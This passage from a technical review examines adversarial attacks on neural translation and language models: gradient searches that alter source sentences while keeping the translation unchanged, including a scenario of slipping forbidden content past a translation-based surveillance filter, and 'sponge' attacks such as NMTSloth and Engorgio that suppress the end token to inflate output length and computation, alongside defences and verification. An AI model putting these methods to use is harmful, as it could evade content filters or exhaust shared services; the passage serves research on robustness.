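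Abijith K P, one of the paper's three authors, describes a more deliberate misuse in his master's thesis, *Adversarial Attack on Neural Machine Translation System*. In his scenario, a surveillance system translates everything people post into one language and uses the translation to decide what to block. An attacker who could add forbidden content without changing the translation would get past it. The 2019 attack could not do this because the attacker cannot choose the new words, which come from a search. The later attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, which hides a chosen sentence, is much closer to this scenario. Wallace and colleagues instead used nonsense to get malicious output from commercial translators.

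### Questions reduced to one word

The idea has a precedent in question answering. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took models that answer a question about a passage and deleted words from the question for as long as the answer stayed the same. At each step they removed the least important word, where the importance of word $x_i$ is the confidence lost without it:

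$$f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the original answer and $x_{-i}$ is the question without that word. They estimated this from the dot product of the word's embedding and its input gradient, which is a first-order estimate of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero.

In one passage, Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's investment on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about such passages were cut to 2.3 words on average. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions and 81 on the full ones.

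These results are less strange than they look, because the model still had the whole passage and could guess the question from it. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that 40% of the questions in the same dataset could lose every word without changing the model's answer. A better example is the question of where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, because the passage gives the practice sites of both teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 even though nobody could then tell which team the question meant.

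A translation model has no separate passage to draw information from. If its output stays the same without some of the source words, the missing content must come from the remaining words or from patterns learned in training.

### Choosing a position and a word

Chaturvedi and colleagues replace tokens instead of deleting them, and they split the problem into choosing a position and choosing a word. Let $L$ be the cross-entropy of the model's original translation, which the attack tries to keep low. The next position to change is the one with the shortest gradient vector among those not yet visited:

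$$r=\arg\min_{i}\;\|\nabla_{e_i}L\|_2$$

If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) at one position and (0.6, 0.8) at another, the lengths are 0.5 and 1. The attack starts with the first position because the translation should depend least on the token there. Gradient length is only a rough guide, so the attack computes new gradients before each choice.

To find the new word, the attack replaces the embedding at that position with a weighted average of the embeddings of all permitted words:

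$$\bar e=\sum_j p_j w_j$$

The weights $p_j$ are probabilities that start out equal, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $p_j$ is $w_j\cdot g$, where $g$ is the input gradient at the mixture. HotFlip ranks candidates by the same dot product but computes it once, at the original word, whereas gradient descent on the weights recomputes it at every step.

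A mixture of words can have a low loss even when none of the words does on its own. Suppose the original embedding is (1, 1) and two candidates have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2). Half of each gives (1, 1), so the model receives the same embedding as before, although neither word is close to the original. The search therefore continues until one word's probability has stayed above 0.9 for ten steps in a row. If this hasn't happened after 1,000 steps, the search stops and takes the most probable word.

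The attack always accepts the first replacement. After that, it changes a new position only if the loss stays below a limit, which is the higher of the original sentence's loss and the loss after the last accepted replacement. If the original loss was 2 and the first replacement raised it to 3, the next may go up to 3. If that one lowers the loss to 1.5, the limit becomes 2, so later replacements can still raise the loss a little. The attack can also revise a position it has already changed if this lowers the loss. It goes through the sentence up to five times, so a sentence of 20 tokens can take 100,000 forward and backward passes.

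For this check, the algorithm as printed uses the loss for the mixture rather than for the word finally chosen. The two losses are close if one word dominates the mixture, but if none does after 1,000 steps, the algorithm could accept a bad replacement.

In the sentence about the light, the attack replaced two of seven tokens, changing "it" to "Bald" and "something" to "passage". The translation hardly depended on either word, because it had already left out "something" and the "es" in "Geht es um" belongs to a fixed German phrase. Still, a literal translation of the new sentence would have mentioned a passage.

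### Results on TED talks

Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked 500 sentences from TED talks in each of two language pairs, English–German and English–French. For each pair, they trained a Transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, using 168,000 sentence pairs for English–German and 192,000 for English–French. All the models used a beam size of five. An attack counted as successful only if the translation stayed exactly the same.

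The table compares HotFlip's ranked swaps with the optimised distribution. Both choose positions by smallest gradient. The share of replaced tokens is averaged over all 500 sentences.

| Model | Swaps: success | Swaps: replaced | Optimised: success | Optimised: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, German | 45.0% | 26% | 61.6% | 41% |
| Transformer, French | 44.0% | 23% | 64.8% | 36% |
| LSTM, German | 31.8% | 22% | 67.8% | 58% |
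| LSTM, French | 40.2% | 19% | 70.8% | 61% |

The number of replacements matters as much as the success rate, because changing one minor word often leaves the translation unchanged. The optimised distribution achieved a higher success rate and made more replacements. Visiting positions in order of gradient instead of at random added 6 to 11 points to its success rate and hardly affected the number of replacements. The order probably matters most at the start, because the attack accepts the first replacement however much damage it does.

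Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is more robust than the LSTM to their method. But the ranked swaps had more successes on the Transformer in both languages, so which model is more robust depends on the attack.

The averages also cover very different cases. According to K P, successful attacks on the German Transformer replaced between 5% and 92% of the tokens, and a sentence with only 5% of its tokens replaced is seldom nonsense.

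The thesis also compares the gradient methods with brute force, which tries every word in the vocabulary. In this test on a simpler LSTM, the attacker changed one word near the end of an image caption and tried to keep the encoder's output as close to the original as possible. For German, HotFlip kept the translation unchanged in 11% to 14% of cases, the optimised distribution in 27% to 31% and brute force in 35% to 39%. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, brute force needs 10,000 forward passes per position, while the optimised search can take 1,000 forward and backward passes. The gradient saves some computation here, but an attacker who can read the model's internal values or probabilities could run the attack without it.

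### Ruling out innocent explanations

Two sentences can correctly have the same translation if they are paraphrases or if they differ only in ways that the target language doesn't express. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar", which would have the same translation in a language that marks neither gender nor continuous tense.

They use their other models as controls. To test whether an attack on the English–German Transformer has only paraphrased the input, they translate the original and altered sentences into French with the French Transformer. If the meaning has survived, the two French translations should be similar. To test whether German lacks a way to express the difference, they translate both sentences with the German LSTM, which would then also have to give them the same translation. The BLEU scores between the paired texts were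 as follows.

| Texts compared | BLEU |
|---|---|
| English sources | 31 |
| German, attacked Transformer | 89 |
| German, LSTM | 21 |
| French, Transformer | 31 |
| French, LSTM | 27 |

Only the attacked model's translations stayed nearly the same. To sum this up in one number, Chaturvedi and colleagues average the five scores, after subtracting the attacked model's score from 100:

$$e=\frac{b_{src}+(100-b_1)+b_2+b_3+b_4}{5}$$

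Here $b_{src}$ is the score for the sources, $b_1$ for the attacked model and the others for the controls. Lower values are meant to indicate a better attack. On the German Transformer, the optimised attack scored 24.35 and the ranked swaps scored 40.10.

The composite has a serious flaw, because only one of its five terms measures whether the translation stayed the same. Replacing every word at random would bring all the BLEU scores close to zero, and the formula would then give about 100 / 5 = 20. An attack that failed completely would look better than the real one, so the separate scores are much more informative.

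The controls are also weaker than they seem, since a model that faithfully translates a few stray words gets a low BLEU score even if the main meaning survives. In one example, the attack changed "So the whole is literally more than the sum of its parts" to "Small the whole is bucks more than number sum Von His parts rank". The German translation of both is "Das Ganze ist mehr als die Summe seiner Teile", which leaves out "so" and "literally". "Von" is German for "of", and "seiner" can mean "his" as well as "its", so most of the original sentence is still there apart from the stray words. If another model translated "bucks" and "rank", its low BLEU score would appear to confirm that the meaning had changed.

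Gupta, He and colleagues, in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (2020), tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on the principle that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. Their tool replaces or removes a word or phrase, discards changes such as synonyms, and reports any pair with identical translations. Without its optional filter for similar sentences, the tool made 452 reports, and human checks found that only 56.6% on average were real errors. With the filter, it made 28 reports, all of them correct. In one case, sentences saying that the South "has emerged" and "has died" as a hub of car manufacturing had the same Chinese translation. This test used readable sentences and needed no access to the models' weights.

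### One model's blind spots

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the examples do not transfer, because the other models translated the altered sentences differently from the originals. This form of attack therefore seems to depend more on access to the target's weights, or at least its probabilities, than the attacks by Sadrizadeh and colleagues did.

By contrast, when Feng and colleagues gave a second model 150 shortened inputs from a three-way classification task, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. But classifiers can easily agree when there are only three labels, and two translation models seldom produce exactly the same sentence. Deletion also keeps some of the original words, which are informative to any model, while the optimised replacements are fitted to one model.

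Although the attacks transferred poorly between models, direct attacks succeeded on all four, at rates between 61.6% and 70.8%. The models share the general weakness but differ in which words the input can lose without changing the output.

### Do the models fail to capture meaning?

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that these models cannot capture the semantics of the source language, but many of their examples do not support such a strong claim. The attack excludes the words of the original sentence but allows their synonyms and other forms. K P considered a paraphrase very unlikely, because a vocabulary of about 30,000 has few synonyms for any word. Yet one altered sentence in the thesis is "Secondly But There re lots others Things viewer we capable implant". Its translation still means "Second, there are many other things we can do", and most human readers would guess that meaning from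 the altered sentence too.

Users often want a translator to guess what the writer meant. Peters and Martins scored translations of misspelt text against the clean sentence, so a model did well if it recovered the intended meaning. By that standard, ignoring the stray words in the example above would be a success. Whether guessing is appropriate depends on whether the damaged text still points to one likely original. Feng and colleagues tested this by asking people to answer the reduced questions, but Chaturvedi and colleagues did not ask anyone to translate the altered sentences.

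The thesis's experiments with a single replacement are better evidence for this conclusion. They used an LSTM trained on 29,000 image captions and excluded replacement words with embeddings close to the original's. Replacing the word at the smallest-gradient position with an optimised word left the translation unchanged for 58.6% of captions in German, 62.2% in French and 56.7% in Czech. The German translation of "A girl plays in a cupcake pool" still described a small pool, and the French translation of a caption about a man looking through a bumper still mentioned a microscope. Since "small" can't be inferred from "cupcake", the model must have supplied these words from the captions it had seen, where people in lab coats presumably look through microscopes.

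These examples show that the model sometimes writes a likely sentence instead of translating its input, but not that it fails to capture meaning in general. Longpre and colleagues make a similar argument about shortened questions. Newer pretrained models such as BERT also kept their answers when questions were cut to two or three words, and were more confident on the short version in 85% of cases. When they trained models to be uncertain about such questions, average performance on other datasets fell by 2.7 points. A model's behaviour on nonsense may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles normal text.

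Similar errors occur in ordinary use. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that became partly unsolvable because "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" received the same Slovenian translation. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that language models often invented translations for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages they handle badly. A few of these translations were built around one key word of the source.

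### Teaching a translator to reject nonsense

Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that their altered sentences have no correct translation, so the usual defence of training on attacked sentences is difficult to apply. It is also harder to say what the model should have produced, although a sentence about a microscope is wrong in any case.

For question answering, Feng and colleagues addressed this by training the model to spread its probability over many answers for nonsense questions. Questions could then be shortened only to 5.0 words on average, instead of 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. But a translation model has to output something, so its uncertainty alone does not warn the reader.

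*Ignorance is Bliss* (Chaturvedi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) tested two fixes for the problem on a Transformer. "Learn to deal" trained the model to translate a clean sentence and its altered version differently. "Learn to ignore" trained it to output a fixed sentence whenever the text was altered. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Training | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.0% | 84.6% |
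| Learn to deal | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Learn to ignore | 27.2% | 37.0% |

The supplementary material for *Ignorance is Bliss* illustrates the attack with examples found by brute-force search, which is further evidence that gradients are not essential. It also shows why a changed translation is a poor goal. One example sentence described something completed in the seventh century A.D. After "learn to deal", when the sentence was altered to include "Agnes .D.", the French translation changed as intended, but it now made the false claim that Agnes had completed the thing.

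With "learn to ignore", the German model outputs "Dieser Satz ist nicht korrekt" (this sentence is not correct). That is more useful to a reader, but the model may also reject clumsy text that people can understand. For example, the French model output the equivalent sentence for "anymore exception another stuff arrived in the similar meanwhile", which was altered from a sentence about another thing happening at the same time and is not much worse than what someone learning English might write.

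No one appears to have published a new invariance attack on translation models in 2025 or 2026. Modern language models could in principle warn the user that a source is meaningless, since they can add comments to a translation. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) ran a similar test, but scrambled the instructions and left the source sentence legible. The models sometimes asked for clarification but often just translated, which was a sensible guess because the readable parts of the prompt made the task fairly obvious. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models do badly at declining questions that have no answer, though it did not test translation.

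Some current ways of scoring translations would also penalise a warning that the source makes no sense. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts a refusal to translate as a form of hallucination, and *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) treats any added explanation as noise. Both rules are reasonable for ordinary sentences, but if developers applied them to nonsense, an invented fluent translation would score better than a warning.

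## Searching for overlong outputs and proving limits on length

Overlong translations can also cause problems. The decoder runs once for every output token, so inputs with very long translations could slow a shared service, and software that expects a short text may fail when it receives a long one. In 2019, Wang and colleagues used gradients to search for inputs with overlong translations. They also tried to prove that one very small model had no such inputs.

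### A loss that stands in for length

Under greedy decoding, the output length $\ell(x)$ is the number of the first step at which EOS has the highest logit. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model satisfies

$$\ell(x)\le K\quad\text{for every }x\in S$$

where $K$ is a limit and $S$ is a set of permitted inputs, such as all sentences that differ from a given one in at most 30% of their tokens. A single input with a longer output shows that the model breaks the limit.

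An attacker cannot find that input by following the gradient of $\ell(x)$, because length is a whole number. A very small change to the input usually doesn't change which token scores highest at each step, so the length stays the same and its derivative is zero. Where the highest-scoring token does change, the length may jump from 10 to 40, and it has no derivative at that point.

The logits change smoothly, though, and decoding continues past step $t$ whenever some other token scores higher than EOS. The attack therefore works with the margin by which EOS beats the best other token. For an output that currently takes $k$ steps, including the one that produces EOS, it minimises

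$$\tilde J(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\max\Big\{z_t^{(\text{EOS})}-\max_{y\neq \text{EOS}}z_t^{(y)},\;-\varepsilon\Big\}$$

This loss is the non-overlapping loss from Seq2Sick, with EOS replacing the original word at every step. The following example uses a translation of two words followed by EOS, with invented logits and $\varepsilon=1$.

| Step | EOS logit | Best other logit | Margin | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
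| 1 | −3 | 4 | −7 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The loss is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. As in Seq2Sick, the clipped steps contribute no gradient, so the search optimizes only the third step, where EOS still has the highest score.

If a change to the input lowers the third margin to −0.5 and leaves the other two below −1, the decoder writes a word at step 3 and continues to a fourth step, whose margin is added to the sum. If EOS leads by 3 at that step, the loss is −1 − 1 − 0.5 + 3 = 0.5, which is higher than before although the output is longer. This is because the loss measures how far the decoder is from continuing past the current output, rather than the output's length. The search makes progress by repeatedly extending the output.

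Wang and colleagues consider finding overlong outputs harder than forcing a model to produce a chosen sentence, because the attacker has no target sequence and the output must be longer than those in the model's training data. The looser goal also helps the attacker, since any token except EOS will do at each step.

### Letting a gradient choose tokens

With an image, the attacker can apply this loss directly to the pixels. For text, Wang and colleagues adjust token scores at each position the attack may change, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The relaxed attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues later adjusted token scores too.

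Gumbel-softmax keeps the input closer to a single token than the plain average of embeddings in Chaturvedi and colleagues' invariance attack. For each token $j$, it draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g_j=-\log(-\log u_j),\qquad \tilde x=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{g+\log p}{\tau}\Big)$$

Adding this noise to the log-probabilities and taking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling a token with probabilities $p$. But taking the highest has no useful gradient, so softmax replaces that step. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a single token.

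For example, let two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and let the random numbers be 0.5 and 0.9. The noise is 0.37 and 2.25, and adding the log-probabilities gives totals of 0.01 and 1.05. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.26 and 0.74. At 0.1, the second token has more than 99.9% of the weight. This draw selects the second token, which should happen in 30% of draws. Since the random numbers do not depend on the scores, the attacker can treat them as constants and compute the gradient with respect to the scores.

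When the search ends, the attack draws a real token for each position from the final probabilities. It draws each token independently, so the resulting sentence may combine tokens in a way that the search never tried.

The printed settings would make this last step very unreliable. Each original token starts with a score of 1 and all others with −1. The attacked model has a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, so the original token's probability starts at 0.02%. The optimiser moves a score by at most about 0.005 per step, or about 4 over the 800 steps of the translation attack. Even if one new token rose by 4 and all the others fell by 4, the new token's probability would be under 8%, and the final sentence would be mostly random. The attack did far better than random text, so the experiments probably used different settings.

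### Results on German–English translation

Wang and colleagues attacked a public German–English model with four-layer LSTMs and attention, which scored 27.6 BLEU on a standard news test. Its training limited outputs to 50 tokens. They picked 100 German sentences of up to 78 tokens, with translations of up to 75 tokens, and let the attack change 30%, 50% or all of the source tokens.

For comparison, they translated 10,000 random variants of each sentence at each of the three levels, a million translations per level. The table shows how many translations exceeded 100 tokens. The last column scales this count down to 800 variants per sentence, the number of gradient steps in one attack.

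| Source tokens changed | Long outputs per million | Expected from 800 variants of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.2 |

When every input token could be changed, about 10% of the gradient attacks produced translations of more than 100 tokens. One three-token input had a 575-token translation.

Wang and colleagues describe this success rate, 10% with every token changed, as 1,000 times that of random search. It is about 1,270 times the random rate with 30% of tokens changed, and about 33,000 times the random rate with every token changed. The published figure therefore seems to compare results for different shares of changed tokens, which understates the advantage when the shares are the same.

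Both ratios, however, compare a complete attack of 800 steps with a single random guess. With 800 guesses per sentence and all tokens changed, random search would be expected to find 0.2 long outputs across the 100 sentences, compared with about 10 for the gradient attack, which is still an advantage of roughly 40 to 1. If random search changed only 30% of the tokens, it would be expected to find about six long outputs with the same number of translations, though these might come from only a few vulnerable sentences. The gradient attack also uses more computation, because each step needs a backward pass. The gradient therefore looks much less important in this comparison than a factor of 1,000 suggests.

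Producing outputs 50 times longer than the input, as the abstract claims, does not distinguish the two methods either. The longest output from random search had 312 tokens for a six-token sentence, a factor of 52. The 575-token translation is 192 times as long as its source.

When the attack could change only 30% or 50% of the tokens, it did poorly compared with random search. One likely reason is that it chose positions at random and kept them for all 800 steps, whereas random search could try new positions with each variant. A gradient attack that also searched for good positions might do better at these levels, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

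### Any vector or only real tokens

To find out what limited the attack, Wang and colleagues kept the same loss and model but let the embeddings at the selected positions take any values, not just those of real tokens. Every attack then produced an output of more than 500 tokens.

This shows that minimising the loss reliably lengthens the output and that the decoder can run for hundreds of steps, so neither the loss nor the decoder explains the low success rate on real text. The difficulty is finding real tokens that have the same effect as the optimised vectors. Few such tokens may exist, or Gumbel-softmax and the final random draw may be poor at finding them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and only the first would offer any lasting protection.

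Later work on language models suggests that the search can be much better. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also combined Gumbel-softmax with a loss that suppresses EOS. They attacked Transformers with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Their loss sums the probability of EOS over all positions. A second term raises the model's probability of the whole text, prompt and response together, so that the prompt leads naturally into a long response. The attack optimises all of this text but keeps only the first 32 tokens as the prompt.

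During the search, the most probable real tokens gave only a slightly higher loss than the mixtures of embeddings. On the largest model, LLaMA-30B, 95% of responses to the attack prompts reached the 2,048-token limit, compared with 12% for ordinary prompts. The attacker could choose all 32 tokens without making them coherent, so this result does not show how well the method would work if most of a source sentence had to be kept.

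The decoding method also affects these results. Wang and colleagues defined length for greedy decoding and tested only that. Dong and colleagues sampled each response. When they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 on the chat model StableLM, the share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 98% to 33%. A prompt that reliably prevents EOS under nearly deterministic decoding can fail once the model sometimes picks a less likely token.

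### Why the outputs repeat

The long translations mostly consist of a few repeated words. In one case, the attack changed a German sentence about handing a weapon through a fence into a jumble that included "namen", "name" and "grammatisch". The English output repeated "names" for hundreds of tokens, with one "grammatically" near the start. In another, the attack replaced the three pieces of "Unzufriedene" (dissatisfied people) with "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat", and the model generated "ICEcat" hundreds of times before producing EOS. Other outputs ended in long strings of question marks.

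At each step, the decoder combines its internal state with the word it has just produced. If it outputs "names" and returns to almost the same state, it will probably output "names" again, and EOS will have about the same low score as before. This would explain how a loss that extends the output one step at a time can produce 575 tokens. Once the attacker has pushed the decoder into a loop, most of the extra length would need no further changes to the source.

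Repetition also tends to make further repetition more likely. In an example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a language model is given a text that repeats "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", and the probability it assigns to each next word rises quickly towards 1 as the sentence recurs. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models may also repeat themselves when they are uncertain what to write, and smaller models do so more often. Jumbled source sentences like the ones above could plausibly cause that uncertainty, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

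Newer models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but has returned in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites recent attacks in which optimised prompts reliably made language models keep repeating themselves.

### An image captioner that stayed brief

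The same loss had almost no effect on Show-and-Tell, an image captioner that encodes a picture with a convolutional network and generates the caption with an LSTM. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 images and allowed every pixel value to change by up to a quarter of its full range. Only one caption exceeded 20 words, the maximum in the training data, and it had 25.

They attribute this to the model's strong preference for short captions and to saturation in the LSTM's gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes through, and its gradient is almost zero when the gate is very close to 0 or 1. The preference for short captions could be real robustness, but saturation might only mean that the gradient was too weak to guide the search.

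*NICGSlowDown* (2022) later introduced an attack that significantly increased captioning models' running time by lengthening their captions. So image captioners are not generally immune, even if Show-and-Tell resisted this particular attack.

### Proving that no longer output exists

When an attack fails to produce an overlong output, an untried input might still produce one. To look for a proof that covers every permitted input, Wang and colleagues translated the question into a mixed-integer program, a problem of maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems and prove that no better solution exists, but this may take impractically long.

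Layers that only multiply by weights and add constants are already linear. The ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, needs one extra variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that its input $a$ lies between −2 and 3, and call its output $b$. The constraints are

$$b\ge 0,\qquad b\ge a,\qquad b\le 3d,\qquad b\le a+2(1-d)$$

If $d=0$, the first and third constraints force $b$ to equal 0, and the second then requires $a$ to be zero or negative. If $d=1$, the second and fourth force $b$ to equal $a$. The four linear constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

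The limits of −2 and 3 come from interval arithmetic. If one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. This value is never negative, so a ReLU would leave it unchanged and the solver has only one case to check. When the pixels can vary more, many ReLUs have inputs that could be negative or positive, and each of these ReLUs can double the number of cases.

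The new part of the method is the encoding of greedy decoding. At every step, each output token $y$ gets its own variable $d_y$, which is 0 or 1, and exactly one of them must be 1. Further constraints ensure that this is the token with the highest logit. The decoder's next input is then

$$\sum_y d_y\,e_y$$

where $e_y$ is the embedding of token $y$. This sum is linear and equals the embedding of the chosen token, so the encoding can continue to the next step. After $K$ steps, the solver looks for

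$$\max_{x\in S}\;\min_{1\le t\le K}\Big[\max_{y\neq\text{EOS}}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(\text{EOS})}\Big]$$

The minimum picks out the step at which the model comes closest to outputting EOS. If the result is positive, the solver has found an input for which the model doesn't output EOS at any of the $K$ steps, so the output is longer than $K$. If it is negative, the model outputs EOS within $K$ steps for every permitted input, which proves the limit.

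Wang and colleagues applied this only to a small model that reads images of one to three handwritten digits and lists the digits from left to right. The model was correct on 91.2% of test images. For each image, they tried to prove that no permitted change could make the list longer than the correct one, giving the solver up to 30 minutes.

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1. When each could change by at most 0.01, neither 10,000 random images nor 10,000 gradient steps per image produced a longer output, and for small changes the solver proved that none existed. The gradient attack succeeded with larger changes, turning the output "6, 1" into "6, 1, 1" within a change of 0.1 and "3" into "3, 3, 5, 3" within 0.25. For a large share of images, the attack failed and the solver ran out of time before reaching an answer.

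Scaling this to translation would be very difficult. With ten digits and EOS, four decoding steps need 44 token variables. A translator with 36,548 output tokens would need about 3.7 million for 100 steps. The LSTM and attention layers in the German–English model also multiply variables together, which linear constraints cannot express exactly. Wang and colleagues present verification as a way to find out whether Show-and-Tell is robust or the attack was too weak, but they did not run it on that model, so their experiments don't answer the question.

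### Has verification reached Transformers?

Researchers have since proved related properties of Transformers, but apparently no one has proved a limit on the length of a Transformer's translations that holds for every input in a set. The closest result concerns models that read text in photographs. In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) proved for many images that small pixel changes could not alter any output character before the end token. Their Vision Transformer had five layers and about 700,000 parameters. With the second-smallest perturbation they tested, they certified between 58.5% and 87.0% of the correctly read images, depending on the dataset.

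That model predicts all its characters at once, which avoids the main difficulty. In the LSTM-based readers that Shao and colleagues also tested, each step depends on the one before, and the bounds loosen as the text gets longer. With the LSTM decoder most similar to a translator's, they struggled to certify words of 11 or more characters. A Transformer translator also feeds each output token back into the decoder, so it would probably have the same problem over much longer outputs.

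Most proofs for Transformers concern classifiers, which have no decoding steps. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tightened the bounds for attention layers in sentiment classifiers but still described the field as at a very early stage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers several generated tokens in a row, but its guarantees are against tampering with the training data, not changes to the input.

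Other methods handle generation step by step, but only for a fixed input. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to one prompt has a given property. Their program explores possible responses in order of probability. The total probability of the completed responses that have the property is a lower bound, and adding the probability of everything still unexplored gives an upper bound. They tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. The method accepts any property that a program can check on a finished response, which would include length, but they did not test length.

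Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, measured how often generation runs too long, using a similar exploration that sets aside unlikely tokens. Across 200 short prompts to a GPT-2 model that writes chemical formulas, they found an average probability of at least 1.8% that the output would be unfinished after 20 tokens. The true figure could be much higher, because the unexplored continuations might also be long. Each result applies to a single prompt, so an attacker could look for a different one.

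A translation service can still guarantee a maximum output length without a proof by setting a cap, but an attacker can make the model use all the computation the cap allows.

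## One-token changes that delay the end of the translation

Developers usually set length caps far above what a normal translation needs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face for *NMTSloth*. They obtained configuration files for 1,438 of them. Of these files, 1,400 set a cap, and 1,370 of the caps were between 500 and 600 output tokens. Most sentences need a few dozen tokens, so an attacker who keeps the model from producing EOS can multiply the model's computation many times over. *NMTSloth* tries to do this by changing a single character or word of the source.

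The extended version, *LLMEffiChecker*, adds models for other tasks and an attack that needs no gradients. It also covers a wider sample of 20,543 configuration files, of which 14,266 set a cap. It reports that 63.44% had a cap above 300 tokens, but does not specify whether this is out of all the files or only those with a cap.

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first on the computational efficiency of translation models under attack. However, Wang and colleagues had searched for overlong translations three years earlier, and Shumailov and colleagues had introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use more time and energy. *NMTSloth* added a test of widely used translators with very small edits, including measurements of the resulting time and energy use.

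### Why output length sets the cost

The encoder processes the source only once, so an extra source word adds little work, but a translation ten times as long needs ten times as many decoder runs. In one example from *NMTSloth*, inserting a letter into a German word raised the translation time on Hugging Face from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23.

The papers mainly count decoding steps because the count does not depend on the hardware. Time and energy rise by similar but not identical amounts. When an English–German model from the research group Helsinki-NLP needed 2,698% more steps, its running time rose by 3,154% on an ordinary processor and 1,954% on a graphics card.

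Chen and colleagues also ran T5, a Google model, on a Samsung phone. Processing an altered sentence 300 times used 30% of the battery, compared with less than 1% for the original. They say that the two sentences differ by one character, but the altered sentence as printed has an extra bracket and a repeated word.

Length alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the difference. The original sentence has 29 words, so a complete translation probably has at least that many tokens. With the cap of 200 listed for T5, the altered sentence could then take at most about seven times as many steps. A higher cap on the phone or the coarse battery reading might explain the rest.

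### Choosing the change

The attack needs a differentiable stand-in for length. Let $p_t^{(y)}$ be the probability of token $y$ at step $t$, and let $o_t$ be the most probable token at that step. For a translation of $n$ steps, *NMTSloth* tries to lower

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(p_t^{(\text{EOS})}+p_t^{(o_t)}\Big)$$

The first term makes EOS less probable. The second makes the current output words less probable. The probability of EOS depends on the words before it, so changing those words may delay the end of the translation. At the last step, EOS is the most probable token, so both terms include its probability.

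This loss tracks translation length less closely than the margin loss of Wang and colleagues. Suppose a translation has two words followed by EOS, and the first word has a probability of 0.8 and EOS has 0.9 at the third step. Lowering the first word's probability to 0.3 reduces $f$ by 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Lowering the final EOS probability to 0.65 reduces it by the same amount, 2 × 0.25 / 3. The translation might not get longer in either case, because the first change may only replace one word with another and the second leaves EOS as the most probable token.

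Another drawback of using probabilities instead of logits is that the gradient shrinks as the probability of the end-of-sentence token approaches 1. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

In the extended study, removing the second term weakened the attack in 20 of 27 comparisons and reduced the number of decoding steps by 18% on average. On the Helsinki model, the increase from changing a single token fell from 2,698% to 1,595%. But on a model from AllenAI, a research institute, the increase rose from 25% to 35%.

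Each round of the attack has three stages.

1. **Finding the critical token.** One backward pass gives the derivative of $f$ for every number in every source embedding. The attack adds up the derivatives for each token and treats the token with the highest total as critical.
2. **Proposing changes.** The attack makes a list of altered sentences that differ at the critical token.
3. **Testing.** The model translates each altered sentence, and the attack keeps the one with the longest output.

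To make more changes, the attack repeats the round on the altered sentence. The experiments allowed up to three.

Adding up the derivatives is a questionable way to measure a token's importance, because positive and negative values cancel. A token with gradient (3, −3) scores 0, while one with gradient (0.5, 0.5) scores 1, although the first is much more sensitive. Chaturvedi and colleagues avoided this by using the length of the gradient vector.

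The proposals come in three kinds:

- A **character change** inserts one letter or digit anywhere in the critical word. An eight-letter word has nine places to insert a character, so 26 letters and ten digits give 324 candidates.
- A **token change** replaces the critical token with any other in the vocabulary, ranked by the first-order estimate. The result is often ungrammatical. In one example, a greeting replaces the subject of a question.
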